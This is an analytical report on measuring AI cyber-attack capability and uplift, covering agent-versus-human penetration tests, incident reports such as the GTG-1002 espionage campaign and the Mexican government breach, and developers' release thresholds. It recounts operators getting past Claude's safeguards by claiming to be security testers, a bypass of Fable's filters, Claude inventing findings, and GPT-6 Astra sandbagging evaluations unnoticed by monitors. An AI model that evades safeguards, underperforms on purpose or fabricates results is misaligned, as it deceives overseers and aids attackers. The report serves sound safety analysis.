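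| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 11 | 55% | 53.2 | $18 |
| Codex with GPT-5 | 7 | 57% | 38.6 | not given |
| CyAgent with GPT-5 | 5 | 80% | 19.4 | not given |

The better version of ARTEMIS beat nine of the ten professionals. Its rank doesn't depend much on the scoring formula, since it would have come second on severity alone and third on technical skill alone. The best professional had a head start from doing a lot of reconnaissance before the official session.

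The study's best-known result is that an agent costs $18 an hour and a professional $60. The $18 version of the agent placed seventh, and the version that placed second cost almost as much per hour as a professional. Over the ten scored hours, each valid finding cost about $30 from the $18 version, $66 from the second-place version and $87 from the average professional.

Those figures leave out the work of checking the reports. One of the cheap version's 11 reports was a duplicate and four were wrong, while the ten professionals together submitted only one duplicate and one wrong report. If a professional spent an hour checking each report, the agents' price advantage would nearly disappear, with each valid finding costing about $140 from either version of ARTEMIS and $149 from a person. A criminal might care less about false reports, because trying an attack that doesn't work often wastes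 little more than time.

The scaffold made a much larger difference on the university network than on CTFs. With GPT-5, ARTEMIS and CyAgent scored almost the same on Cybench (48.6% and 45.9%), but ARTEMIS scored nearly three times as much as CyAgent on the network. Lin and colleagues think ARTEMIS adds planning and persistence, which would help little on short puzzles, rather than security knowledge. Each agent ran only once on the network, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

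The agents sometimes failed for reasons unrelated to security. ARTEMIS missed a serious flaw that eight of the ten professionals found, because it required clicking through a graphical interface. But ARTEMIS broke into an old server that the professionals had given up on because their browsers would not load its page.

ARTEMIS had missed four flaws that people found. To find out why, the researchers ran it again with different amounts of information and up to two hours per attempt. It found at least three of the four with the most detailed hints, but at most one when told only which machine to examine. Lin and colleagues conclude that its main weakness was recognising flaws, not exploiting them. However, one attempt per condition is weak evidence, and results from RangeBench, which had far more runs, suggest that agents have trouble with both.

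The network was real, but its defence was not fully realistic, because the IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked. The participants also had much less time than the one or two weeks of a typical penetration test. Nobody used an agent as an assistant, so the study doesn't measure uplift.

### AISI's test from the inside

When AISI tested the staging copy of its own research platform, the attacker started with even more access. In one approach it had a researcher's command-line access to a developer's virtual machine, and in another it had the platform's private source code, neither of which a real outsider would have.

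Finding the five-step route to other users' data cost less than £150 in tokens. AISI's engineers could follow the route once they saw it, but thought a routine review would probably have missed it. An agent working alone found the underlying fault, and so did a security researcher who approved each of the model's actions and followed up the best leads by hand. The £150 figure covers one success, and AISI doesn't say how many attempts failed, so the expected cost is unknown.

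Unlike most test-range networks, this one had the same monitoring as the live system. A basic commercial alerting product flagged none of the agent's activity. A more advanced one flagged some of it, including repeated attempts to take on other identities. AISI doesn't report whether these alerts would have come early enough for defenders to stop the attack.

The exercise gives a company a good estimate of what a dishonest employee, or a criminal who had taken over an employee's machine, could do with an agent. It provides almost no evidence about what someone could do starting from the company's public website.

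### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it named GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the group broke into "a handful" of them.

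Anthropic's account makes it possible to separate what the model did from what people supplied.

| Part of the operation | Claude | People |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Very little | Selected the organisations |
| Reconnaissance | Mapped services and looked for weaknesses, mostly unaided | Set the task |
| First access | Wrote and tested attacks, then carried them out | Approved the move from looking to attacking |
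| Moving between machines | Collected credentials and tested where they worked | Approved their use, especially on sensitive systems |
| Reaching the objective | Extracted data and sorted it by value | Made the final decision on what to take |

People also built the framework that divided the attack into small tasks and passed them to Claude. Each task looked legitimate by itself. The operators told Claude they worked for security companies and were testing defences, which got them past its safeguards for a while.

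Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. It bases this on the volume and speed of requests and on patterns of activity, but doesn't explain exactly what the percentage measures. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes, which would make the human share of the time 1% to 14%.

Claude's share of the work doesn't measure uplift, because it would be 80% to 90% whether Claude saved the group's own staff a month of work or made possible an operation they could never have carried out themselves. Since this was a well-resourced group that mostly used standard, freely available tools, it seems more likely that Claude let the group attack more organisations at once than that it gave the group a new ability.

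The campaign resembled a limited-information test in that the operators entered a target and Claude worked out what was there. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, reporting credentials that didn't work or secrets that turned out to be public, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The models of late 2025 are now old, however, and AISI's later results on Zero Energy suggest that the obstacle has shrunk.

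### The breach of the Mexican government

In the best-documented case of 2026, someone used Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to break into nine Mexican government agencies between December 2025 and mid-February 2026, according to the security company Gambit Security. Check Point's *AI attacks are no longer experimental* explains that researchers learned of the AI's role only after they recovered material, including long conversations with Claude, from servers that the attacker controlled. The evidence therefore doesn't depend on a developer's own records.

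Gambit asked a second company, Dragos, to examine the part of the campaign aimed at a water utility serving the Monterrey area. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* draws on more than 350 recovered files, most of them malicious scripts written by AI. Claude planned the intrusion and wrote and deployed the tools, while the attacker used GPT models for analysis. Each developer, looking only at its own service, would have seen just part of this activity.

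Again, the person chose whom to attack. Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) describes how the attacker named the federal tax authority as the target and claimed to be taking part in a bug bounty, which pays people for reporting flaws. Claude objected when the instructions included hiding traces of the activity. The AI had more influence on the choice of targets once the attacker was inside. A Gambit executive quoted in Security Boulevard's *Hacker Uses Claude, ChatGPT AI Chatbots to Breach Mexican Government Systems* said that it produced thousands of reports with instructions for the operator on which internal systems to attack next and which credentials to use.

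ThreatCluster's *AI-Driven Cyberattack Compromises Nine Mexican Government Agencies* reports that about 75% of the commands on the victims' systems ran through Claude Code. This is a share of commands, while the 80% to 90% reported for GTG-1002 is a looser estimate of effort, so the lower figure doesn't show that the Mexican attacker relied on AI less.

Even this case has gaps. ThreatCluster and Check Point describe a single attacker, but Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* describes a small group, and the difference matters a great deal when estimating how much the AI added. Live Science also repeats Gambit's count of 195 million stolen identities and tax records. Mexico has only about 130 million people, so the count presumably includes companies, duplicates or people who have died. Gambit had an interest in a dramatic story and had announced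 $61 million in funding the week before it broke. However, Anthropic confirmed that it had found and banned the accounts involved.

The agencies were also poorly defended. The attacker exploited at least 20 flaws, and ThreatCluster calls outdated security practices a significant factor. A skilled person might have broken in without AI, though perhaps not into nine agencies in under three months.

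### Why incident reports can't give an uplift figure

To calculate uplift, we need an attacker's success rate both with a model and without it, and an incident report gives at best the first. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, describes a French-speaking activist who used Claude against 42 organisations and got inside at least 14 of them, or 33%. The uplift was 5 percentage points if the activist would have got into 12 without AI, but 31 points if they would have got into only one. We can't tell from the records which is closer, because nobody observed the activist attacking the same organisations without Claude.

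Anthropic uses the word "uplift" for these cases and assesses it by looking at how AI changed an attacker's speed, scale and depth. Its investigators compare the attacker with their own idea of what such a person could normally do, and they have no control group to check that idea against. Their judgement still has some value because they know what past attacks looked like. For example, when a single person builds a searchable database from tens of millions of stolen records, it is reasonable to infer that AI saved a lot of labour.

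Most attack reports don't give a success rate. The Hacker News' *CyberXero Uses Claude Code in Campaign That Stole Over 628,000 Ukrainian Records* (2026) reports that one group accessed 429 website administration panels with Claude Code's help. Without the number of sites the group tried, the count could be high because the tool was very effective or because the group tried a great many sites. Reports also rarely include people who asked a model for help, failed and gave up.

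The attackers we know about are an unusual sample. *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes a novice who breached 14 companies with AI agents doing most of the work, but who left serious gaps in that work. A more careful novice might never have made the news.

Larger collections of cases have the same problem. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, after its automated safeguards or investigators had found them. GovTech Review's *Anthropic study reports on AI use in cyber attacks* (2026) says the analysis covered only the banned accounts for which the company had enough detail. Someone who asked three harmless-looking questions leaves little detail, so the sample probably leans towards people who used Claude heavily. Anthropic's September report is even more selective,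 and the company warns in it that the cases "aren't typical misuse".

A developer often has something to gain from reporting an attack, because announcing that it disrupted one makes it look vigilant and its model look powerful. But it also has to admit that its safeguards failed for a time, which may discourage it from publishing some cases. Anthropic's disclosure that Claude invented findings is more believable because it is unflattering. Developers' reports also leave out what an attacker does with another company's model, or with one running on the attacker's own computer, because the developer can't see that activity. Anthropic acknowledges that its view of GTG-1002 was limited to Claude.

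Counting AI-assisted attacks over time doesn't show whether AI helps attackers. Suppose 1,000 break-ins happen every year, and the share involving AI rises from 10% to 90%. Reports of AI-assisted attacks would increase ninefold, even though the number of break-ins stayed the same. The attackers might be working faster, or they might just have adopted AI tools, as nearly everyone who writes software has.

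Incident reports are more useful for checking whether tests start from realistic conditions. Most of the intrusions that Anthropic linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, began with compromised credentials. In one, the attackers went from a developer's stolen token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. For attackers like these, a test that supplies a credential is more realistic than one that supplies only an address. Across the September cases, people still chose the targets and reviewed the results, so it is also realistic for a test to name the target.

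The reports also contain evidence about evasion, which most ranges don't measure. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents checked whether security products could detect its malicious software, and rebuilt the software until the products no longer detected it. This is consistent with GPT-6 Astra's weak scores on Irregular's evasion challenges, because people had designed the group's process and the model had no such help. A model's poor score when tested alone may therefore understate what a skilled group could do with it.

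Better data on uplift would have to cover attacks with and without AI. Companies that investigate break-ins could record how long each intruder took to get from first access to stolen data, whatever tools the intruder used, and compare the times before and after a major model release. A sharp fall within months would be some evidence that the model made attackers faster. It would still be hard to interpret, because defenders get the new model too. If it helps them catch slow intruders before any data is stolen, the average time for successful attacks would fall even if no attacker had become faster.

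## How test results enter release decisions

When a developer decides whether to release a model, there are no reports yet of attacks using it, so the decision depends on tests. Many developers have written safety policies with capability thresholds, levels of ability that trigger stronger safeguards or delay a release. They use test results to judge whether a new model has reached one.

### Ruling an ability in or out

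If a model completes a task at least as hard as the one the threshold describes, without cheating, it has the ability. A failure rules the ability out only if the testers elicited the model's capabilities well and the test was no harder than the real task.

Suppose evaluators think a model is equally likely to have or lack an ability, and a model that lacks it would pass the test by luck 1% of the time. The table compares a well-elicited test, which a capable model passes 90% of the time, with a poorly elicited one, which it passes 20% of the time.

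| | Well-elicited test | Poorly elicited test |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the model is capable, if it passes | 99% | 95% |
| Chance that the model is capable, if it fails | 9% | 45% |

The 45% comes from Bayes' rule, which updates a probability in light of new evidence:

P(capable | fails) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.99) ≈ 0.45

Passing either test is strong evidence that the model is capable, but failing the poorly elicited one barely changes the original estimate of 50%. Cheating weakens the evidence from a pass. If incapable models could pass the well-elicited test 30% of the time by looking up answers, a model that passed would have only a 75% chance of being capable.

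Limited-information tests often resemble poorly elicited ones, because a capable model may run out of time or tokens before it finds a way into the network. Success on a limited-information test is therefore good evidence that a model has the ability, but a developer needs a test with full information and ample time and tokens to rule the ability out.

A model might also fail a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the company's model GPT-6 Astra could underperform in evaluations without its monitors noticing. OpenAI had pushed Astra to evade the monitors, so this doesn't show that the model would sandbag unprompted. Still, a low score from such a model would be weaker evidence of safety than the same score from an older one.

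### Two ways to reach "Critical"

OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, has two levels for cyber capability, High and Critical. A model reaches Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- **Zero-day condition:** without human intervention, the model can find unknown flaws in many hardened, critical real-world systems and build working exploits for them, at every level of severity.
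- **End-to-end condition:** the model can devise and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets from start to finish, "given only a high level desired goal".

The end-to-end condition describes an attack made with limited information about the target. The zero-day condition sets no such limit, so a developer can test for it by giving the model the target's source code.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that the company could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model still in development. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of tests. It paused any internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent for risky actions. OpenAI acted before it had shown that the model was dangerous, so this approach places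 the burden of proof on showing that a model is safe.

OpenAI had concluded by 1 September that GPT-6 Astra met the threshold (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026). The company had delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. It released the model on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement.

### The evidence OpenAI used

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the tests behind the rating. OpenAI had retired its own CTF collection and CVE-Bench because recent models scored too close to the maximum. One replacement, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in a browser component, along with the source code and the repair for each. Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried.

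OpenAI discounts this result because the flaws may have been in the model's training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then succeeded by recalling a different published flaw. The company therefore built a second set from 20 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better on this set than GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

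The most direct evidence for the zero-day condition came from long tests on widely used, hardened software. OpenAI's experts supervised for safety and checked the results, but were not allowed to suggest ideas or steer the research. Astra had the source code, web access and up to 64 subagents (further agents working under it). It broke out of a browser's protections after 29 hours. The experts then found that the test copy lacked some of the public version's protections and asked Astra to adapt its attack, which took another 12 hours. In a separate operating system test, Astra went from an ordinary user's rights to full control within 12 hours.

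These results show that the model can do such work at least sometimes. They are weaker evidence for the claim about "many" systems, because OpenAI describes two successes without saying how many targets Astra failed to break. A human also intervened by asking for the browser attack to be adapted, though this took little skill once somebody had noticed the missing protections.

Nearly all of this was white-box testing, which is realistic for open-source products but not for a company's private software. One benchmark in the system card withheld the source code, and Astra fully solved 99.2% of its 262 reverse-engineering challenges within four attempts, compared with 68.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Understanding a program without its source is only part of attacking it, but the result suggests that hiding the code would not have protected the targets in the white-box tests much.

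### How far the outside testers disagree

Irregular found that Astra never defeated a fully hardened target, and AISI's view is that the Zero Energy results support the Critical rating. These can both be true because they concern different parts of the threshold.

Irregular tested individual products, so its finding mainly concerns the zero-day condition. It conflicts more directly with OpenAI's own browser result than with AISI's findings. Different test conditions may explain that conflict. OpenAI's experts gave the model web access, many subagents and 41 hours to work on the browser, while OpenAI reports that Irregular worked in sandboxes without public internet access. The targets may also have differed.

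Irregular also found that the model failed, which is weaker evidence than a success would be. Astra solved none of the challenges in the top tier of Irregular's FrontierCyber test, but that tier has only seven.

AISI's result concerns the end-to-end condition and closely fits that condition's wording about a high-level goal. But a configuration error let the models skip the outer defences, so the result supports the rating only if an attack on a hardened target can begin inside those defences.

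OpenAI needed only one of the two conditions, and its summary of the evidence follows the zero-day condition. A strict reader could say that neither has been fully demonstrated, because "many" systems and "hardened" targets have no agreed meaning. The evidence seems more than sufficient as a reason to strengthen safeguards. Astra had broken the current version of a hardened browser, and waiting to count how many other products it could break would have meant releasing it with weaker protections in the meantime.

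AISI published its results on 1 December, too late to inform the September decision, so they served only as a check on it. By then a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was also publicly available. OpenAI rates both models Critical, although the newer one was much faster and cheaper on Zero Energy. Like a saturated benchmark, the rating can't reflect that improvement, because Critical is the highest level. To keep its safeguards in pace with its models, a developer would need to report speed and cost alongside the level.

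### What the rating changed

OpenAI released the model despite its Critical rating. The Preparedness Framework allows this if the model's safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm. An internal safety group makes a recommendation, and the company's leaders decide.

The safeguards had to address both the risk that a criminal would use the model for an attack and the risk that the model would attack something without being asked. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more reliably, added filters that check conversations as they happen, and extended its monitoring for unauthorised actions to outside users. Without the filters, Astra refused 91.5% of harmful cyber requests in a test of prompts designed to get around its refusals, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Four outside companies then tried to defeat the whole system, and none found a method that OpenAI judged serious enough to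 meet its criteria.

These protections also restrict defenders. A security team often builds a harmless demonstration of an attack to find out whether a flaw in its own system is real. Astra completed 2.4% of OpenAI's test tasks of this kind with standard access and 92% with Daybreak Blue, a programme for vetted defenders. For authorised simulated attacks, the figures were 7.4% and 76.9%. The model had the skill in both cases, so the difference is a fairly direct measure of what a defender loses outside the programme.

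That loss probably falls hardest on small organisations. A bank's security department can go through vetting, while the one technician at a rural hospital may not know the programme exists. OpenAI acknowledged before the release that the safeguards would cause more friction than it ultimately intended, and gave advanced cyber access first to a small group of testers. It also lists compromised trusted accounts among the threats it plans for, because each new member adds an account that a criminal could steal.

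### Anthropic's releases of Mythos and Fable

OpenAI chose a general release with safeguards, but Anthropic restricted access to its model. In April 2026, it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, citing a leap in hacking ability. They used the model to secure their own software through Project Glasswing, which gave defenders a head start. When the maker of a widely used program repairs a flaw, everyone who installs the update benefits, including people outside the programme.

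Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. These findings support Anthropic's caution, though less strongly than the publicity did. Attackers who can exploit flaws faster are dangerous even if they are no better at finding them, because many organisations take weeks to patch flaws that are already public.

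Mythos's lead over other models was short. On 30 April, Willison (2026) noted that AISI had found OpenAI's GPT-5.5 comparable to Mythos, and that GPT-5.5 was already generally available. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports AISI's view that the recent gains were not limited to one family of models. Within weeks of each other, two companies made different release decisions about models with similar capabilities. Those decisions may still be consistent, because the risk from a released model depends on its safeguards as well as its skill. But once a comparable model is public, restricting another one protects people only to the extent that the public model's safeguards work.

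In June, Anthropic released one underlying model as Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of Glasswing partners, and as Claude Fable 5, which had strong safeguards and went to the public. A capability test with the safeguards off would give the same result for both, so the decision to release Fable depended entirely on how well its safeguards worked.

The US government soon challenged that judgement. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) recounts that Amazon researchers had found a way to get Fable to identify several software flaws and to demonstrate how to exploit one of them. On 12 June, three days after the release, the government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality quickly enough, so it switched both models off for everyone. Willison (2026) quotes the company's statement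 that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern.

Anthropic then checked whether the bypass had given anyone a new capability. It found that less capable models could identify the same flaws, and that all eight models it tried, including its small model Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. If that is right, someone who already had Haiku gained nothing from the bypass on that task. The comparison is convincing for the behaviour in Amazon's report, but it doesn't cover what a more determined person might have got from Fable by developing the same method further. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to find the bypass harmless.

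The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access to Fable returned the next day. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls the settlement a fragile truce. Anthropic had added a filter that blocks the reported method more than 99% of the time but also interrupts harmless programming work more often. If Anthropic was right that weaker models could do the same things, the filter inconvenienced programmers and defenders but did little to limit attackers.

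Anthropic and several partners have since started to draft a common scale for judging such bypasses. They propose to rate a bypass by how far it takes someone beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. Amazon's method would have scored low on the first criterion.

### Two ratings below the threshold

Developers of less capable models have to argue the opposite, that their models have not reached a threshold. The company Reflection did this for Beam, its first open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run). The Reflection Team's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) rates Beam's cyber risk as Limited. Under Reflection's policy, a Limited model doesn't materially change the balance between attackers and defenders or expand the threats relative to comparable open-weight models.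 A Critical model would contribute decisively to severe harm in a way that existing open models, or frontier models without robust safeguards, could not.

Both definitions make the rating depend on what is already available. Reflection ran Beam on 50 of Irregular's private CTF-style challenges. Beam solved 9 of the 14 easy challenges and about half of the 21 medium ones, but not the single expert challenge. It solved the second-highest number of the 14 hard challenges among the models compared. The two strongest models solved 31 of the 50 challenges each. Reflection concludes that Beam is in line with comparable open models and can't carry out a difficult intrusion alone.

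Poor elicitation may have lowered Beam's scores. Most of the models solved all or nearly all of the easy challenges, but Beam missed five of them while doing better than most on the hard ones. A model that does well on hard challenges should rarely lack the skill for easy ones, so something else may have stopped it, such as a refusal or a problem with the scaffold. Reflection used its own general-purpose scaffold, untuned for security work, and acknowledges that a better one could raise the scores materially, but doesn't think this would change the conclusion. That is plausible for the gap between Beam and an expert attacker. It is less plausible for the claim that Beam is no better than other open models, since solving a few more challenges could change its rank among them.

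Amazon's policy defines its threshold as uplift over public tools and research. In *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework*, Krishna, Memelli and colleagues (2026) ask whether the model enables a non-expert to find and exploit high-value flaws. They conclude that it does not, and cite two kinds of evidence.

On Cybench, the public CTF collection, Nova improved on an earlier Amazon model by 7.5%, mostly on the easiest tasks. Krishna and colleagues call this a performance "uplift", but it compares two models and doesn't measure how much either one helps people. Expert testers then used the model on practice networks from Hack The Box. They first let it work alone, then gave it more context where it had failed, and finally worked alongside it. This is a sensible order for ruling out an ability because each stage makes the task easier. If the model still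 fails with an expert's help, missing information is unlikely to be the reason.

The testers found only a marginal improvement, which was in cloud security and "within 10% of human baseline". Krishna and colleagues don't say how many people took part or describe a control group, so the 10% is hard to interpret. Experts are also the wrong people for testing how much a model helps non-experts, who have much more to gain. Amazon was capable of running a larger study, since nearly 800 people took part in its research on whether Nova would help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. That study found a meaningful gain in the radiological part, and Amazon added safeguards in response.

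Krishna and colleagues also describe some of Nova's failures in CTF tasks as a sign of responsible behaviour, because the model stopped short of aggressive attacks. Those failures support the low rating only if Nova was unable to attack. If it was unwilling, the test measured its safeguards and may have missed its skill. The rating is probably right, given that Nova struggled with moderately difficult puzzles, but it is based on evidence of low capability and not on a measurement of uplift.

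### Why open weights change the decision

Anthropic switched Fable off within hours of the government's order, but a developer can't switch off a model whose weights it has published, because the copies are on other people's computers. It also can't add a filter after someone finds a bypass, close a criminal's account or see what users are doing. Anyone with enough computing power can retrain the model to refuse less. For an open-weight release, the safeguards-off score is therefore the best guide to what attackers will get.

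Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released Kimi K3 as an online service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the model's weights by 27 July. Shortly before that deadline, AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the model. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July. The model's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting attacks during the tests.

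The table gives the main results. GLM-5.2 was the most cyber-capable open model before K3. The last column shows the average for the leading US models, which the institutes tested with system-level safeguards off.

| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached on The Last Ones (of 32) | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| ExploitBench flaws taken to full code execution (of 41) | not given | 0 | 20 |

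K3 also finished The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, so it can sometimes take over a small, weakly defended network once someone has given it access, and anyone with the weights can keep retrying.

The ExploitBench result is useful for ruling out the ability to turn a known flaw into full control of a program. The benchmark gives the model the flaw, which makes the task easier than if the model also had to find it. K3 failed to gain full control in all 41 cases, so its true success rate on similar flaws under those conditions is probably below about 7%. However, the institutes could run only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and an attacker with the weights would have years to build a better scaffold.

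Moonshot later published the weights, as TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* confirms. Any developer that now judges a new open model against those already released, as Reflection did, can count K3 among them. This is the main danger of judging only marginal risk. If each new open model gives attackers 5% more than the best one before it, nobody may consider any single release a material change, but after ten releases the total increase is 63%:

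1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63

Open models also limit how long a closed developer's access restrictions are useful. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) quotes AISI's finding that recent open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, down from a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The gap was somewhat longer on cyber ranges. If the gap stays the same, an open model comparable to GPT-6 Astra would appear in the first half of 2027. The vetting and filters around Astra would then have given defenders several months to find and repair flaws before attackers could use an open model instead.

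Openness benefits defenders. Reflection points out that outsiders can inspect an open model and look for its weaknesses. A security team can also run one on its own machines without sending a confidential network plan to another company or waiting for approval from a programme like Daybreak Blue. These benefits are a good reason to publish a model that adds little to what attackers have, but a weaker reason if the model could break into many hardened systems, because the developer could not undo a mistaken release.

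### Capability or demonstrated uplift

Developers don't agree on what a threshold should measure. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) collected the cyber thresholds in force in January 2026. This table summarises some of them.

| Developer | What the threshold measures |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | What the model can do without a person, against hardened targets |
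| Meta | Whether the model can fully automate an attack on a well-protected company for much less than the black-market price, or in a short time |
| Google | Whether the model gives enough uplift in high-impact attacks to cause additional severe harm |
| Amazon | Uplift over public tools for a moderately skilled attacker |
| Microsoft | Uplift for a low-skilled attacker, or new abilities for an expert one |
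| Magic | Among other tests, a tenfold fall in an expert attacker's costs |

Capability is a practical measure to use because a developer can test it before release. Trials with people are slow, as RAND's showed, and small ones often miss real effects, so a developer could truthfully report no significant uplift from a model that helped attackers a great deal. Uplift also has no meaning when a model attacks by itself, because there is no human attacker whose results can be compared with and without the model. A threshold that addresses OpenAI's concern about unauthorised actions must therefore be based on capability.

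On the other hand, a capability threshold can restrict capabilities that attackers already have. An organisation's defenders may then lose a tool while criminals use an equivalent one from another developer. The June dispute over Fable is an example, if Anthropic's comparison with weaker models was correct. Measuring uplift against the tools attackers already use would avoid such restrictions and show which attackers to worry about. A model that helps novices needs different safeguards from one that speeds up a government's hackers.

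Waiting for demonstrated uplift before restricting a model also takes away defenders' head start. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone while it ran a trial, attackers would have received it on the same day as software makers. Software makers need more time because they have to repair many flaws and then wait for customers to install the updates, while an attacker needs only one flaw. Defenders would have had easier access to the model but less time to fix flaws before attackers could exploit them.

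Jackson and colleagues object that many policies compare a new model with earlier AI systems instead of with people who have no AI, which can make a growing danger look like normal progress. But the comparison with earlier systems is still useful, because withholding a new model can't remove what attackers already have. A developer could report both figures. Suppose novices succeed at some attack 2% of the time without AI, 40% with existing models and 45% with a new one. The developer could use the 5 points added by the new model to help decide whether to release it, and the 43 points added by AI as a whole to help judge whether its earlier decisions were sound.

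A reasonable compromise is for developers to add safeguards based on a model's capability and adjust them based on uplift. When a model first shows a dangerous ability, the developer would restrict it and give defenders early access. The developer could then relax the filters for tasks where trials or comparisons showed little gain over existing tools. This works for a closed model, whose filters can change every week, but the developer of an open model would have to determine the uplift before publishing the weights.

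### Thresholds as probabilities

Jackson and colleagues criticise current thresholds for treating risk as either present or absent, and for using words such as "meaningful" and "material" without defining them. A 2023 draft of OpenAI's policy was more exact, suggesting that a model could count as high-risk if it more than doubled an operator's productivity on key cyber tasks. Later versions dropped the figure, and Jackson and colleagues don't know why.

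One proposal is to use Bayesian networks, in which each uncertain fact is a node with a probability, and arrows show which facts affect which others. When a new test result arrives, the network recalculates the probabilities that depend on it. The probabilities could be based on benchmarks, tests with people, records of past attacks and expert opinion.

A small invented network shows how this would work for a hardened company. One node is whether a model can get in from outside, another is whether it can take over the network once inside, and a successful attack requires both. If evaluators start at 50% for each and treat them as independent, the chance that the model can do the whole attack is 25%. A result like the one on Zero Energy, which starts inside the network, might raise the second node to 95%:

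0.50 × 0.95 ≈ 0.48

The chance of a complete attack rises to about 48% rather than 95%, because the test provided no direct evidence about getting in. But a model that is good at one part of an attack is probably good at the other. If the evaluators add an arrow to represent this, and the Zero Energy result raises the chance of getting in to 70%, the chance of a complete attack becomes about 67%. The network shows both assumptions, so someone who disagrees with the 70% can change it and see how much the chance of a complete attack changes.

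The method's results can be no more reliable than its inputs, and for attacks with new models many of those would be expert guesses. Jackson and colleagues worked through an example on phishing (deceptive messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money), not on network intrusion. They expect the first networks built with this method to be small and to answer narrow questions. Someone would still have to decide how much risk is too much. When OpenAI said in August that it could not rule out Critical capability, it was in effect judging the probability too high to ignore, but it gave neither the probability nor the limit. A developer that published both could still set the limit too high, but outsiders could then challenge either figure.
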